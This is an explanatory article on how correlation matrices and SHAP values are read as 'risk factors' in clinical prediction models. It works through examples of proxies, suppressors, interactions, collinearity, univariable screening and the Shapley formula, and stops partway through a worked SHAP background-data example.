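# Correlation matrices and SHAP as explanations of risk factors in clinical prediction models

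## What can "explaining the risk factors" in a prediction model mean?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of having a disease now or developing a health outcome later. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SCORE2, which cardiologists use to estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk from age, smoking, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol. Statisticians call a model's input variables predictors, while machine-learning papers call them features. Some models are simple enough to fit on a card. The review *Risk prediction models for intracranial hemorrhage in acute ischemic stroke patients* lists a score for brain haemorrhage after clot-dissolving treatment. The score assigns one point each for age over 60, a severe stroke, high blood glucose and a low platelet count. Bleeding occurred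 in 2.6% of patients with no points and in 37.9% of those with three or more.

Researchers who publish a clinical prediction model usually want to report which predictors matter, as well as how well the model predicts. Many include a correlation matrix, a SHAP plot, or both. A correlation matrix is a table of the pairwise correlation coefficients among the variables in a dataset, usually coloured as a heat map. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a fitted model's output for each patient among the predictors. SHAP values can therefore change with the model, while the correlation matrix depends only on the patient data. Researchers use both to identify "risk factors", a term that has at least four meanings in these papers.

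### From predictors to a probability

Logistic regression is the usual formula for a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up a term for each predictor to get the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 10% is about −2.2 and 90% about +2.2. The formula uses log-odds because any value converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, whereas a sum on the probability scale could easily fall outside that range.

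Take an invented model for death within 90 days among older people who visit an emergency department:

log-odds of death = −4.0 + 0.6 × (decades over age 70) + 0.7 × (low oxygen) + 1.2 × (blood test ordered)

The last two predictors are 1 for yes and 0 for no. An 80-year-old with normal oxygen and a blood test has log-odds of −4.0 + 0.6 + 1.2 = −2.2, a risk of 10%. Low oxygen would raise the same patient's log-odds to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. For a 70-year-old with no blood test, low oxygen raises the log-odds from −4.0 to −3.3 and the risk from 1.8% to 3.6%. The same 0.7 therefore adds eight percentage points to one patient's risk and less than two to the other's. The odds ratio is constant, because adding 0.7 to the log-odds doubles the odds for everybody. SHAP plots often use the log-odds scale too, so it helps to check the axis before reading a bar as a change in risk.

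Gradient-boosted trees, the method behind XGBoost, add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. They can capture curved relationships and interactions that a plain logistic regression misses. However, the model has no single coefficient for age, because the effect of age may depend on oxygen, blood pressure and any other variable in the trees. SHAP provides a way to describe each variable's contribution without such coefficients.

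### Four questions in one phrase

Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, complained that the term covers both variables that predict a disease and variables that explain it, and advised researchers to avoid it. Few researchers have followed this advice. Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, examined 66 observational articles from the Lancet, BMJ and JAMA families of journals and found the term in 59. Medical journals often discourage causal language in observational research, so authors seldom write "cause". They still imply it, for instance when they write of association throughout a paper and then treat its risk factors as targets for action. Writing "association" does not make the research question clear either. The review *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* found that 43% of its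 tuberculosis articles had an unclear research question, frequently because their only stated aim was to examine associations.

Attempts to fix the vocabulary have not converged either. The tutorial *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (2025) ties risk factors to association studies and keeps a separate term, "causal factor", for what controlled experiments establish. *The prophet’s rite of passage*, from the same year, defines a risk factor as something "due to" which a person is at higher risk, which sounds a good deal like a cause. It is safer to put the phrase aside and ask four plainer questions about a variable:

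- **Association:** does it go with the outcome in the data?
- **Reliance:** does the fitted model's output change when the variable's value changes?
- **Added information:** does it improve the prediction once the other predictors are known?
- **Cause:** would changing it change what happens to the patient?

These questions can have different answers for the same variable. Blood tests are a good example because in most hospitals someone has to decide to order one. *Prediction of 90-day mortality in older patients after discharge* (Hofman, Lucke and colleagues, 2016) studied 3,291 patients aged 70 or over who came to the emergency department of Leiden University Medical Center in 2012. Nurses and doctors there ordered blood tests only when they saw a medical reason. The relevant variable here is whether they ordered a test, regardless of its result.

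The association is strong. Of the 2,521 patients with a test, 318 (12.6%) died within 90 days, compared with 29 (3.8%) of the 770 without one. These counts give a correlation coefficient between ordering and death of only about 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1, because most of the tested patients also survived. A reader scanning a heat map for dark squares would therefore miss the association.

The Leiden group's evidence on added information comes from Cox regression, a relative of logistic regression that models the rate of death over time. Before adjustment, patients who had a test ordered died at 3.52 times the rate of those who did not. After adjustment for age, sex, time and way of arrival, presenting complaint, medical specialty, vital signs and pain score, the ratio was still 3.44 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 5.56). The decision to test evidently carried information that the other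 variables missed, perhaps the clinician's impression of the patient. Patients who came in with shortness of breath died at 3.22 times the rate of patients with limb problems, but adjustment cut the ratio to 1.43, with an interval (0.83 to 2.45) that includes no difference. Breathing rate and oxygen saturation were already in the model and presumably carried much of the same information. An adjusted ratio is only indirect evidence of added information; the direct check is to fit the model with and without the variable and compare the predictions in new patients.

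A model's reliance on a variable depends on which variables the modeller includes. In the Leiden model, switching a patient's entry from "none performed" to "performed" multiplies the predicted death rate by 3.44. If the modeller leaves that variable out, the model's reliance on it is zero, although the patients and the association are unchanged. If a modeller instead includes the laboratory results but no variable for whether tests were ordered, a boosted-tree model could infer that decision from the missing values, since patients with no sodium measurement died at 0.36 times the rate of those whose sodium was normal. Sodium would then rank as an important predictor partly because of whether it was measured, rather than its level in the blood.

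Staff ordered blood tests for patients who looked ill, and the illness caused the higher risk of death, not the tests. If a hospital stopped testing, its patients' predicted risk would fall without any deaths being prevented.

Hospitals outside the Netherlands show the same pattern. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) analysed the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and found that the mere presence of an order was associated with three-year survival for 233 of 272 laboratory tests. Patients who had the test did worse for most of the 233, but better for 22, some of which doctors typically order at routine check-ups. Survival also varied with the hour of the test, because doctors mostly see sick people in the middle of the night. Patients with a normal white-cell count taken at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, against 93.0% for patients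 with an abnormally low count taken at 4 pm.

Mistaking a predictor for a cause is easier, and has worse consequences, when the variable is biologically plausible than when it is something like the timing of a blood test. Schooling and Jones cite HDL cholesterol, which predicts heart disease well enough to be included in the Framingham risk score. Drug companies developed a class of medicines, the CETP inhibitors, which failed before genetic studies and trials indicated that HDL was a predictor and not a cause.

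### The heat map beside the SHAP plot

*Establishment and validation of a clinical prediction model for perioperative pneumonia* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is an ordinary paper that mixes the four questions. The researchers studied 698 hip-fracture patients over 65 who had previously had a stroke, 244 of whom developed pneumonia around the time of surgery. They used LASSO, which shrinks weak coefficients to zero, to select eight of 26 candidate variables, and they call these eight "independent risk factors". One figure combines a correlation heat map, a SHAP summary plot, a plot of how predictors vary together, and a "waterfall" chart that breaks down the prediction for a single patient.

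In a SHAP summary plot, each predictor has a row containing one dot per patient. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, which is how much the predictor raised or lowered the model's output for that patient. Its colour shows whether the patient's value for that predictor was high or low. The rows are usually ordered from the largest mean absolute SHAP value to the smallest. Li and colleagues name albumin, haemoglobin, age and BNP (a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain) as the core predictors, based on their SHAP analysis. They also report from the heat map that albumin and haemoglobin are positively correlated.

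Haemoglobin is on the SHAP shortlist, although its average was similar in patients who developed pneumonia (111.3 g/L) and those who did not (113.2 g/L), and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.18). Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease is missing from the shortlist, although it was three times as common in the pneumonia group (21% against 7%). These results are compatible because SHAP ranks variables by how much the model relies on them, which can differ from how strongly each is associated with pneumonia in a group comparison.

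The discussion section goes further and credits the SHAP analysis with "clear targets for clinical intervention", such as better nutrition. The study did not test whether raising a patient's albumin affects pneumonia, though feeding frail patients well may be sound advice on other grounds. The paper's main model also had an area under the ROC curve (the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without) of 0.92 in the patients used to build it, but only 0.74 in those held back. Given that large a drop, the model has probably learned some chance patterns in its training data, and its SHAP values would reflect those patterns too.

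Other papers use similar wording. *Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment* (2026) describes a negative SHAP value as a "risk-reducing (protective) effect", although the value only means that the feature lowered the model's output. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* (2026) says that earlier work on Alzheimer's disease validated SHAP for "risk factor identification", but does not specify which kind of risk factor.

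### How common SHAP has become

Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, found SHAP in 63 of 76 studies (83%) published between February 2017 and June 2023. XGBoost was the most popular model, tried in 51 studies. The review included only studies that had applied an explanation method of this general kind, so the 83% is SHAP's share among papers that explain their models, not a measure of how many prediction papers do so.

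*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of patients with sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 64 included some form of explanation, most often SHAP, and 44 used boosted trees as their main model. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies of diet, exercise, sleep and stress. Only 22 used explanation methods, and 21 of those used SHAP. The share of studies that explain their models therefore differs widely between the two fields, but SHAP was the most common method in both reviews.

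Caterson and colleagues report that authors seldom justified choosing SHAP, and that most of the publications emphasised explanation methods for causal reasoning, especially during the early period of COVID-19. Some studies also ranked predictors by permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when one predictor's values are shuffled. These rankings often differed from the SHAP rankings, but the researchers said little about the difference. This omission matters if a later team picks only the top few variables for further study. In the sepsis literature, Mazza and colleagues found that explanations were usually rankings of predictors across all patients, produced after the model was finished. Few studies connected these rankings to a risk threshold or a treatment decision. Mazza and colleagues also judged 45 of the 75 studies to be at high risk of bias, so many of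 the rankings describe models that may not deserve much trust.

A correlation matrix measures the association between variables, two at a time. SHAP measures how much one fitted model relies on each predictor in a chosen set of patients, so Carriero and colleagues class its output as description rather than explanation. Comparing models fitted with and without a predictor tests whether it adds information. Establishing that a predictor causes the outcome requires a randomised trial, or an observational study designed around one specific causal question.

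## Does a correlation matrix show what a model relies on?

A correlation matrix cannot show what a model relies on, because researchers can draw it from the patient data before they have decided which model to fit. If two teams built models from the same patients, one using age and blood pressure and the other using cholesterol and smoking, the matrix would be the same for both.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, fitted two models to 297 patients assessed for coronary artery disease: a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. One figure shows a single correlation heat map beside the regression's coefficients and two importance rankings for the forest. Both models relied heavily on chest-pain type, the number of major vessels visible on X-ray imaging and the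 result of a thallium heart scan. The paper concludes that "the correlation of features is consistent across models", but the models shared a ranking of predictors, and the correlations would have been the same even if their rankings had been opposites.

### How to read the coefficients

The usual coefficient is Pearson's r. Its formula multiplies each patient's distance above or below the average on one variable by their distance on the other, averages these products over all patients, and divides by the product of the two standard deviations. r lies between −1 and 1. At either extreme every patient falls on a sloping straight line, and at 0 the best-fitting straight line is flat.

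Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks instead of values. It equals 1 whenever the patient who is higher on one variable is always higher on the other, even if the relationship is curved. If x follows a bell curve and y is x³, Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is 0.77. *Regression without regrets* (Heinze, Baillie and colleagues, 2024) recommends Spearman's coefficient when the planned model allows curved relationships. Spearman's coefficient also suits laboratory values, which often have a few very high readings.

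For two yes-or-no variables, Pearson's formula simplifies to the phi coefficient. Let a be the number of patients with both characteristics, b and c the numbers with only the first or only the second, and d the number with neither:

phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For blood tests and deaths in Leiden, a is 318, b is 2,203, c is 29 and d is 741, which gives the coefficient of 0.12 mentioned earlier. Phi can reach 1 only when the two variables are equally common, so rare variables tend to show weak correlations in a heat map.

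None of these coefficients suits a variable with several unordered categories. The public dataset that Lin and colleagues used codes chest-pain type from 1 to 4, and renumbering the types would change every correlation in the chest-pain row of the matrix.

In a correlation matrix that includes the outcome, one column gives each predictor's correlation with the outcome, and the rest gives the predictors' correlations with each other. Readers who want risk factors look at the column, though the rest is often more useful. In *Automated Machine Learning to Develop Predictive Models of Metabolic Syndrome in Patients* (2023), Boitor, Stoica and colleagues used ten predictors to predict metabolic syndrome, a cluster of problems such as high blood pressure and raised blood sugar, in 296 hospital patients. To save space, they split the predictors into two groups of five and drew a matrix for each,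 with the outcome in both. The matrices show all ten correlations with the outcome but omit the correlations for 25 of the 45 pairs of predictors, because the two predictors in each of those pairs are in different groups.

### A strong correlation with an unused predictor

Suppose an outcome y equals x1 plus random noise, both with a variance of 1. Another predictor, x2, also has a variance of 1 and correlates with x1 at 0.8, but is linked to y only through x1. The best model uses x1 alone. Changing x2 does not change the model's output, so the model's reliance on x2 is zero.

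The matrix nevertheless shows a substantial correlation between x2 and the outcome. The variance of y is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The covariance of x2 with y is 0.8, because the noise is unrelated to x2. Dividing 0.8 by 1.41 gives a correlation of 0.57, not far below the 0.71 for x1. Here x2 is a proxy, a predictor that carries information about the outcome only because it is correlated with another variable.

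Now suppose that another team never measured x1. Its best model is 0.8 × x2, which explains 32% of the variance in y, compared with 50% for the model that uses x1. The second team's model relies entirely on x2. The correlation between x2 and y is 0.57 in both cases, even though the x1 model ignores x2.

### No correlation with a predictor the model needs

A model can also rely on a variable that has no correlation with the outcome. Let s be the signal that a doctor wants to measure and d an unrelated disturbance, each with a variance of 1. The outcome y equals s. One measurement, x1, equals s + d, and another, x2, equals d. The correlation between x2 and y is zero because d is unrelated to s. Yet the best model is x1 − x2, which removes the disturbance and recovers s exactly. x1 alone explains half the variance in y, and adding x2 explains the rest.

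Statisticians call x2 a suppressor, a predictor that has little or no correlation with the outcome but improves prediction by removing noise from another predictor. Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that the older definitions of a suppressor partly contradict one another. In their clinical example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. They simulate glucose as 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast is unrelated to whether a patient has it.

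Their numbers imply the following formula:

log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate

In the simulation, a patient with a glucose of 125 who ate 20 units of carbohydrate at breakfast has a 96% probability of diabetes. For a patient with the same glucose who ate 60 units, the average, the probability is 3%, because breakfast accounts for most of the rise in glucose. Any model that ignored carbohydrate would misjudge many patients, even though carbohydrate has a correlation of zero with diabetes.

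A reader with a calculator could detect the suppressor from the whole matrix. For a linear regression with two predictors, the coefficient of x2, measured in standard deviations, is

b2 = (r2y − r12 × r1y) / (1 − r12²)

where r12 is the correlation between the predictors and r1y and r2y are their correlations with the outcome. In the s and d example this gives (0 − 0.71 × 0.71) / (1 − 0.5) = −1. In the proxy example it gives (0.57 − 0.8 × 0.71) / (1 − 0.64), which is zero. The complete set of Pearson correlations thus determines the best linear model for a given list of predictors. But hardly anyone does this sum by eye for 20 predictors, and the result says nothing about a boosted-tree model or a regression with a different list.

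Researchers disagree about whether to call a suppressor important. The answer depends on whether "important" refers to reliance or association, a distinction that *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also draws. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) use association as their standard in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They analyzed several explanation methods mathematically on a version of the s and d problem and showed that most give the suppressor some importance. Permutation importance does so whenever the noise in the two measurements is correlated. Its score is a mistake by their standard but correct as a measure of reliance, since shuffling x2 would make the predictions worse. A reader may mistake the score for evidence that the variable is linked to the disease.

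A predictor can also have a correlation of zero because its relationship with the outcome changes direction. Both low and high blood potassium can be dangerous. In a hypothetical group of 300 patients, 20 of the 100 with potassium of 3.0 mmol/L die, 5 of the 100 at 4.2, and 20 of the 100 at 5.4. The fall in deaths from 3.0 to 4.2 cancels the rise from 4.2 to 5.4, so Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are both zero. A model that can fit a curve would rely heavily on potassium, because potassium separates patients with a 5% risk from those with a 20% risk.

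The cancellation depends on who is in the sample. If 150 of the patients had low potassium and 30 had high potassium, with the same risks at each level, Pearson's coefficient would be about −0.10. A kidney unit with the reverse mix would find about +0.10. Two hospitals could therefore report opposite correlations even though each potassium level carried the same risk in both.

A correlation matrix can also miss predictors that interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose 25% of transplants fail when donor and recipient differ on some yes-or-no marker, and 5% fail when they match. Half of donors and half of recipients have the marker, independently. Whether or not the donor has the marker, half the transplants are mismatched, so 15% fail. The donor's marker therefore has zero correlation with failure, and so does the recipient's. A decision tree that splits on both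 markers can separate the 25% group from the 5% group, but a logistic regression without an interaction term would give both markers coefficients near zero.

Martin and Haufe use an interaction to argue that looking at predictors one at a time is not enough, but their example needs a correction. They multiply two variables coded 0 and 1 to get the outcome, so each variable still has a correlation of about 0.58 with it. The argument works if the variables are coded −1 and 1. Exact cancellation also depends on how common the marker is. If only 30% of recipients had it, the failure rate would be 19% for donors with the marker and 11% for donors without it, so the donor's marker would correlate with failure. Pure interactions are probably uncommon in patient data for this reason, but partial ones can still make a predictor look much weaker than it is.

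In Boitor and colleagues' study, DMFT, a count of decayed, missing and filled teeth, had no significant linear correlation with metabolic syndrome, yet it ranked fifth of ten predictors by mean absolute SHAP value in both final models. They correctly explain that a predictor can contribute to a model without a linear correlation, but they do not investigate why DMFT did. In their SHAP plot, high DMFT is associated with higher predicted risk, which makes a simple U-shaped relationship less likely. Suppression, interaction or a chance pattern in the roughly 207 patients used for training could still explain DMFT's contribution.

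### Choosing predictors one at a time

Many research teams choose a model's variables by univariable screening. They use the predictor–outcome column, or equivalent tests, to compare each candidate separately with the outcome, and they keep those with a small P value. The correlations then do affect what the model relies on, because it cannot use a variable that the team has discarded. In the examples above, screening would keep the unused proxy and discard the breakfast carbohydrate, the potassium and both transplant markers.

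Simulated data can reveal such errors because the researchers know which predictors have real effects. In one dataset analysed in *Effects of Influential Points and Sample Size on the Selection and Replicability* (2022), testing predictors one at a time missed two continuous predictors that affected the outcome and selected one that did not. The paper attributes this largely to confounding, in which other variables related to the outcome distorted the results because each model included only one predictor.

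Screening is also sensitive to chance. A correlation of 0.12, like the one between blood tests and death in Leiden, is highly significant in 3,291 patients. In a study of 300 patients, a true correlation of that size would be significant at the usual 5% level only just over half the time. Two small studies of the same population could easily disagree about whether to include the variable, and chance would tend to have exaggerated the association in those that kept it. The CHARMS checklist, published as *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, describes a related problem called "predictor selection bias", in which screening picks up predictors with large but spurious associations, making overfitting more likely.

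Statisticians have long warned against univariable screening. *Review of guidance papers on regression modeling in statistical series* examined series of statistical articles in medical journals and found that none recommended it, though one article demonstrated it in an example. Researchers still use it. *Risk of bias in prognostic models of hospital-induced delirium for medical-surgical units* found it in most of the studies it reviewed, and *In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome* found it in ten. In *Methodological Quality of Prognostic Models for Periodontitis*, six of 11 data-driven studies used either univariable screening or stepwise selection, which adds or removes predictors according to what each contributes alongside the others.

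The usual advice is to choose predictors from clinical knowledge before looking at how they relate to the outcome in the data. *Enhanced Risk Stratification for Children and Young Adults*, a study of childhood leukaemia, favours this approach because it preserves the validity of later estimates and tests. It also notes that univariable screening shares the faults of stepwise selection and tends to perform worse, since it ignores variables that look insignificant on their own. If the list is still too long, a team can shorten it without using the outcome. In a study of 14,691 Viennese patients with suspected bacteria in the blood, Heinze and colleagues identified 14 of 51 candidate predictors that a team could drop because their values were mostly zero, often missing or largely duplicated by other predictors. The delirium review also suggests principal component analysis, which combines correlated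 predictors into fewer scores.

Methodologists agree less on whether to let the data choose among predictors once they are all in one model. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* reports that some generally caution against it, while others accept it if the sample is large and the researchers check that the selection is stable. Researchers often judge sample size by the number of events per variable, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the number of patients in the smaller outcome group divided by the number of candidate predictors. The hip-fracture study by Li and colleagues had about nine, which is not many for this kind of selection.

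### What the matrix is good for

A correlation matrix is a good way to check data before fitting a model, although it is a poor guide to what the model relies on. Heinze and colleagues recommend a matrix or heat map of the main predictors as a routine step. They leave out the outcome so that the team cannot adjust its plans to fit the associations it hopes to find. As an extra safeguard, they suggest shuffling the outcome among patients in the copy of the data used for checking, which removes the predictors' real associations with the outcome but keeps their correlations with each other.

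Comparing Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients can expose coding errors. *Explainable machine learning models for mortality prediction in patients with sepsis* (Diwan, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 patients in intensive care. Its table of patient characteristics gives a maximum oxygen saturation of 1010% and a maximum respiratory rate of 732 breaths a minute. These are presumably typing errors, either in the data or only in the table. If the 732 was in the data and the other readings had a standard deviation of 6, that one patient would account for more than 95% of the variance in respiratory rate. Pearson's coefficients for respiratory rate would then mostly reflect the error, while Spearman's would barely change, because 732 would count only as the highest rank. In the Vienna data, the two coefficients differed by more than 0.1 for 23 of 1,225 pairs of predictors, few enough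 for a person to inspect each scatterplot.

An unexpectedly strong correlation with the outcome may mean that a predictor leaks the outcome. A model meant to detect undiagnosed diabetes, for example, should not include a metformin prescription, because doctors prescribe it after the diagnosis. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) uses "data leakage" for a different problem, in which data used to develop a model end up in its evaluation. The metabolic syndrome study may contain a milder case of a predictor leaking the outcome. Metabolic syndrome correlated strongly with cardiovascular risk, but part of that correlation may come from overlapping definitions. Cardiovascular risk scores usually include blood pressure and cholesterol, and high blood pressure and low HDL cholesterol are two of the five criteria for metabolic syndrome. One of the models also classified every patient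 in the test set correctly, which is a good reason to check for such overlap.

Checking for leaks this way means looking at the outcome column, which Heinze and colleagues advise against during planning. A team can avoid the conflict by first asking when and how staff recorded each predictor, and looking at the column only after fixing the analysis plan.

The predictor–predictor block shows which variables largely duplicate each other. In the Vienna data, the total white-cell count and the neutrophil count had a correlation above 0.8, because neutrophils are the most numerous type of white cell. Their separate coefficients would be hard to interpret, because neutrophils can rise while the total stays fixed only if other white cells fall. Heinze and colleagues suggest replacing the total with the count of all white cells except neutrophils, which keeps the same information and removes the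 high correlation. When two predictors are strongly correlated, a model could also divide its reliance between them in several ways, and SHAP could do the same with the credit it assigns.

Diwan and colleagues kept all 138 of their variables because most showed no significant correlation or "predictive power score" (a measure that can also detect curved relationships). There could still be important exceptions. Prothrombin time and INR ranked second and fifth in their SHAP chart, but INR is prothrombin time converted to a scale that can be compared across laboratories, so a reader might mistake one clotting problem for two.

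### Dependence that pairs of variables do not show

A correlation matrix compares variables two at a time, so it can miss a dependence among three or more. The Vienna laboratory also reported five types of white cell as percentages of their combined total. The five must add up to 100, so any four determine the fifth. Yet if all five had the same variance and every pair were equally correlated, each correlation would be only −0.25, which would look too weak on a heat map to cause concern.

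The variance inflation factor (VIF) detects this. To calculate it for a predictor, fit a linear regression that predicts it from all the other predictors, and find R², the share of its variance that they explain. Then

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A predictor unrelated to the others has a VIF of 1. An R² of 0.8 gives a VIF of 5, and an R² of 0.9 gives 10. For the five percentages, R² is 1, so the VIF is infinite. With only two predictors, R² is the square of their correlation, so the pair correlated at 0.8 in the proxy example has a VIF of 2.8. The VIF is the factor by which the variance of a regression coefficient grows compared with uncorrelated predictors. The standard error grows by the square root of the VIF, so a VIF of 14 makes it about 3.7 times as large.

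*Disrupted reinforcement learning during post-error slowing in ADHD* gives the reason for using the VIF as well as pairwise checks: a variable may pass every pairwise check and still be almost a combination of several others. The paper treats values below 5 to 10 as acceptable, while Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings*, say that researchers often regard values above 10 as high. These cut-offs are conventions. In Vienna, the white-cell and neutrophil counts had VIFs above 7 among the predictors considered most important, and above 14 when those of medium importance were added. The other predictors therefore explained more than 85% of their variance in the smaller set and more than 92% in the larger one. These figures understate the overlap because the VIF assumes linear relationships, and the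 values rose when Heinze and colleagues allowed for curved ones.

*Large-scale school scoliosis screening in a multi-ethnic, high-altitude region of southwestern China* dropped body mass index because its correlations with height and weight were 0.89 and 0.88, then confirmed that every remaining variable had a VIF below 5. Lin and colleagues used only the heat map, and inferred from its mostly weak correlations that their 13 predictors had "limited multicollinearity", meaning little overlap. They may be right, but weak pairwise correlations cannot establish this.

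Correlation among predictors does not necessarily make predictions worse. Leeuwenberg and colleagues simulated patients based on 740 people treated with radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, and compared eight ways of predicting dry mouth and swallowing problems from the radiation dose to nearby organs. Higher collinearity did not affect predictive performance, but it made the choice of predictors less stable from one simulated sample to the next, particularly for methods such as LASSO that discard many of them. The researchers recommend against using the data to select predictors when collinearity is high, because readers will assume that the included predictors are more strongly associated with the outcome than the excluded ones.

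The choice matters in radiotherapy because doctors use these models to compare and adjust treatment plans. If a model gives an organ a coefficient of zero only because its dose is closely correlated with the dose to a neighbouring organ, a plan that minimises the predicted risk could expose that organ to more radiation even though it is vulnerable.

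## How does SHAP divide a prediction among its predictors?

SHAP compares a fitted model's output for one patient with the model's average output over a group of comparison patients, and divides the difference among the predictors. Each predictor's share is its SHAP value for that patient.

### Sharing out a 40-point difference

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from two yes-or-no predictors, old age and high lactate. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The predicted risk is 10% with neither factor, 20% with old age alone, 25% with high lactate alone and 50% with both. The risk with both factors is 40 percentage points higher than with neither, and the task is to divide those points between age and lactate.

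Each factor's share depends on the order in which we add the factors. If we add age first, the risk rises by 10 points to 20%, and lactate then adds another 30. If we add lactate first, it adds 15 points and age then adds 25. We have no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley's method averages each factor's contribution over both. Age gets (10 + 25)/2 = 17.5 points and lactate gets (30 + 15)/2 = 22.5, which add up to the total increase of 40.

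The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the general formula in 1953 as a way for players in a cooperative game to divide their winnings. In SHAP the players are predictors:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of predictor i, n is the number of predictors, and S is any group of predictors that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the output when only the predictors in S are known. The sum runs over every such group, so φᵢ is a weighted average of how much the output changes when predictor i joins each one. The weight of a group is the probability that exactly its members come before i when the predictors are in random order (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

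*Practical guide to SHAP analysis* (Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) works through an example in which the players are three drugs. Alone, drug A produces a response rate of 40%, B 50% and C 60%. A with B gives 70%, A with C 65%, B with C 80%, and all three together 90%. A therefore adds 40 points if it comes first, 20 after B, 5 after C and 10 after both. Its share is the average of these gains over all orderings of the drugs. A comes first in a third of the orderings and last in another third, so the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the average is 20.8 points. B gets 33.3 and C gets 35.8, and the three shares add up to 90, apart from rounding.

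### The four axioms

The usual argument for the formula is that it satisfies four axioms, which Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) set out for biomedical prediction in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*. Efficiency means the shares add up to the whole difference. Symmetry means two predictors get equal shares if they make the same difference to every group. Under the dummy axiom, a predictor that never changes the output gets zero. Linearity means that if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its SHAP values are the sums of theirs. Biccari and colleagues use a version of this axiom called additivity. Linearity is convenient for boosted trees because software can explain each tree separately and add the results.

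Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four axioms, and the age and lactate example shows why. We can split the predicted risks into a starting value of 10% and three parts: 10 points for old age, 15 for high lactate, and another 15 only when both are present. Lactate is a dummy in the age part, so age gets all 10 points. For the same reason, lactate gets all 15 in its part. Age and lactate are interchangeable in the joint part, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 7.5. Linearity lets us add the parts, which gives 17.5 points for age and 22.5 for lactate. Any set of outputs can be split this way, so the axioms always determine a single answer.

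SHAP splits the joint 15 points evenly because of the symmetry axiom, not the data. Old age adds 10 points to the risk of a patient with normal lactate and 25 points to that of a patient with high lactate. The SHAP value of 17.5 for old age matches neither figure and hides a difference that a doctor might want to know.

Other formulas drop one of the axioms. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also considers the Banzhaf value, which gives every group the same weight. For the three drugs, the Banzhaf values are 18.75, 31.25 and 33.75. They add up to 83.75 instead of 90, so the Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency.

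The uniqueness proof takes v(S) as given, so it doesn't establish how v(S) should be defined. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) list many ways of defining it for a prediction model. Because these definitions give very different results, they conclude that the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as a reason for choosing one method.

### Filling in the absent predictors

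In the drug example, a trial could measure the response to A and B without C. A logistic regression that uses age and lactate cannot calculate a risk from age alone, because its formula requires both values. Some tree models accept missing values, but a missing value can itself carry information, as the unmeasured sodium did in Leiden.

One solution is to refit the model without the absent predictors. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe an older method that refits the model for every group of predictors. With 20 predictors, this requires fitting more than a million models, and the result describes all of them together instead of the one doctors would use.

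SHAP keeps the fitted model and borrows values from other patients, known as the background data. The version called marginal SHAP, or interventional SHAP, works as follows:

1. Choose the background patients, for example a few hundred from the training data.
2. Choose a group of predictors to treat as present. Copy the patient's values for those predictors into every background patient's record, and leave the rest of each record as it was.
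3. Run the model on the altered records and average the outputs. This average is v(S).
4. Repeat for every group, and put the results into the Shapley formula.

When no predictors are present, v(S) is the base value, which is the model's average output over the background patients. A patient's SHAP values add up to the model's output for that patient minus the base value.

The shares of 17.5 and 22.5 points came from a background of one imaginary patient with neither factor. The shares change if the background is instead ten patients: four with neither factor, three with old age only, one with high lactate only and two with both. Their average predicted risk is 22.5%. If we make all ten old but leave their lactate alone, seven have a predicted risk of 20% and three have 50%, for an average of 29%. If we instead give all ten high lactate and leave their ages alone, the average is 37.5%. Age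 now gets (6.5 + 12.5)/2 = 9.5 points and lactate gets (15 + 21)/2 = 18, although the model and the patient are the same.

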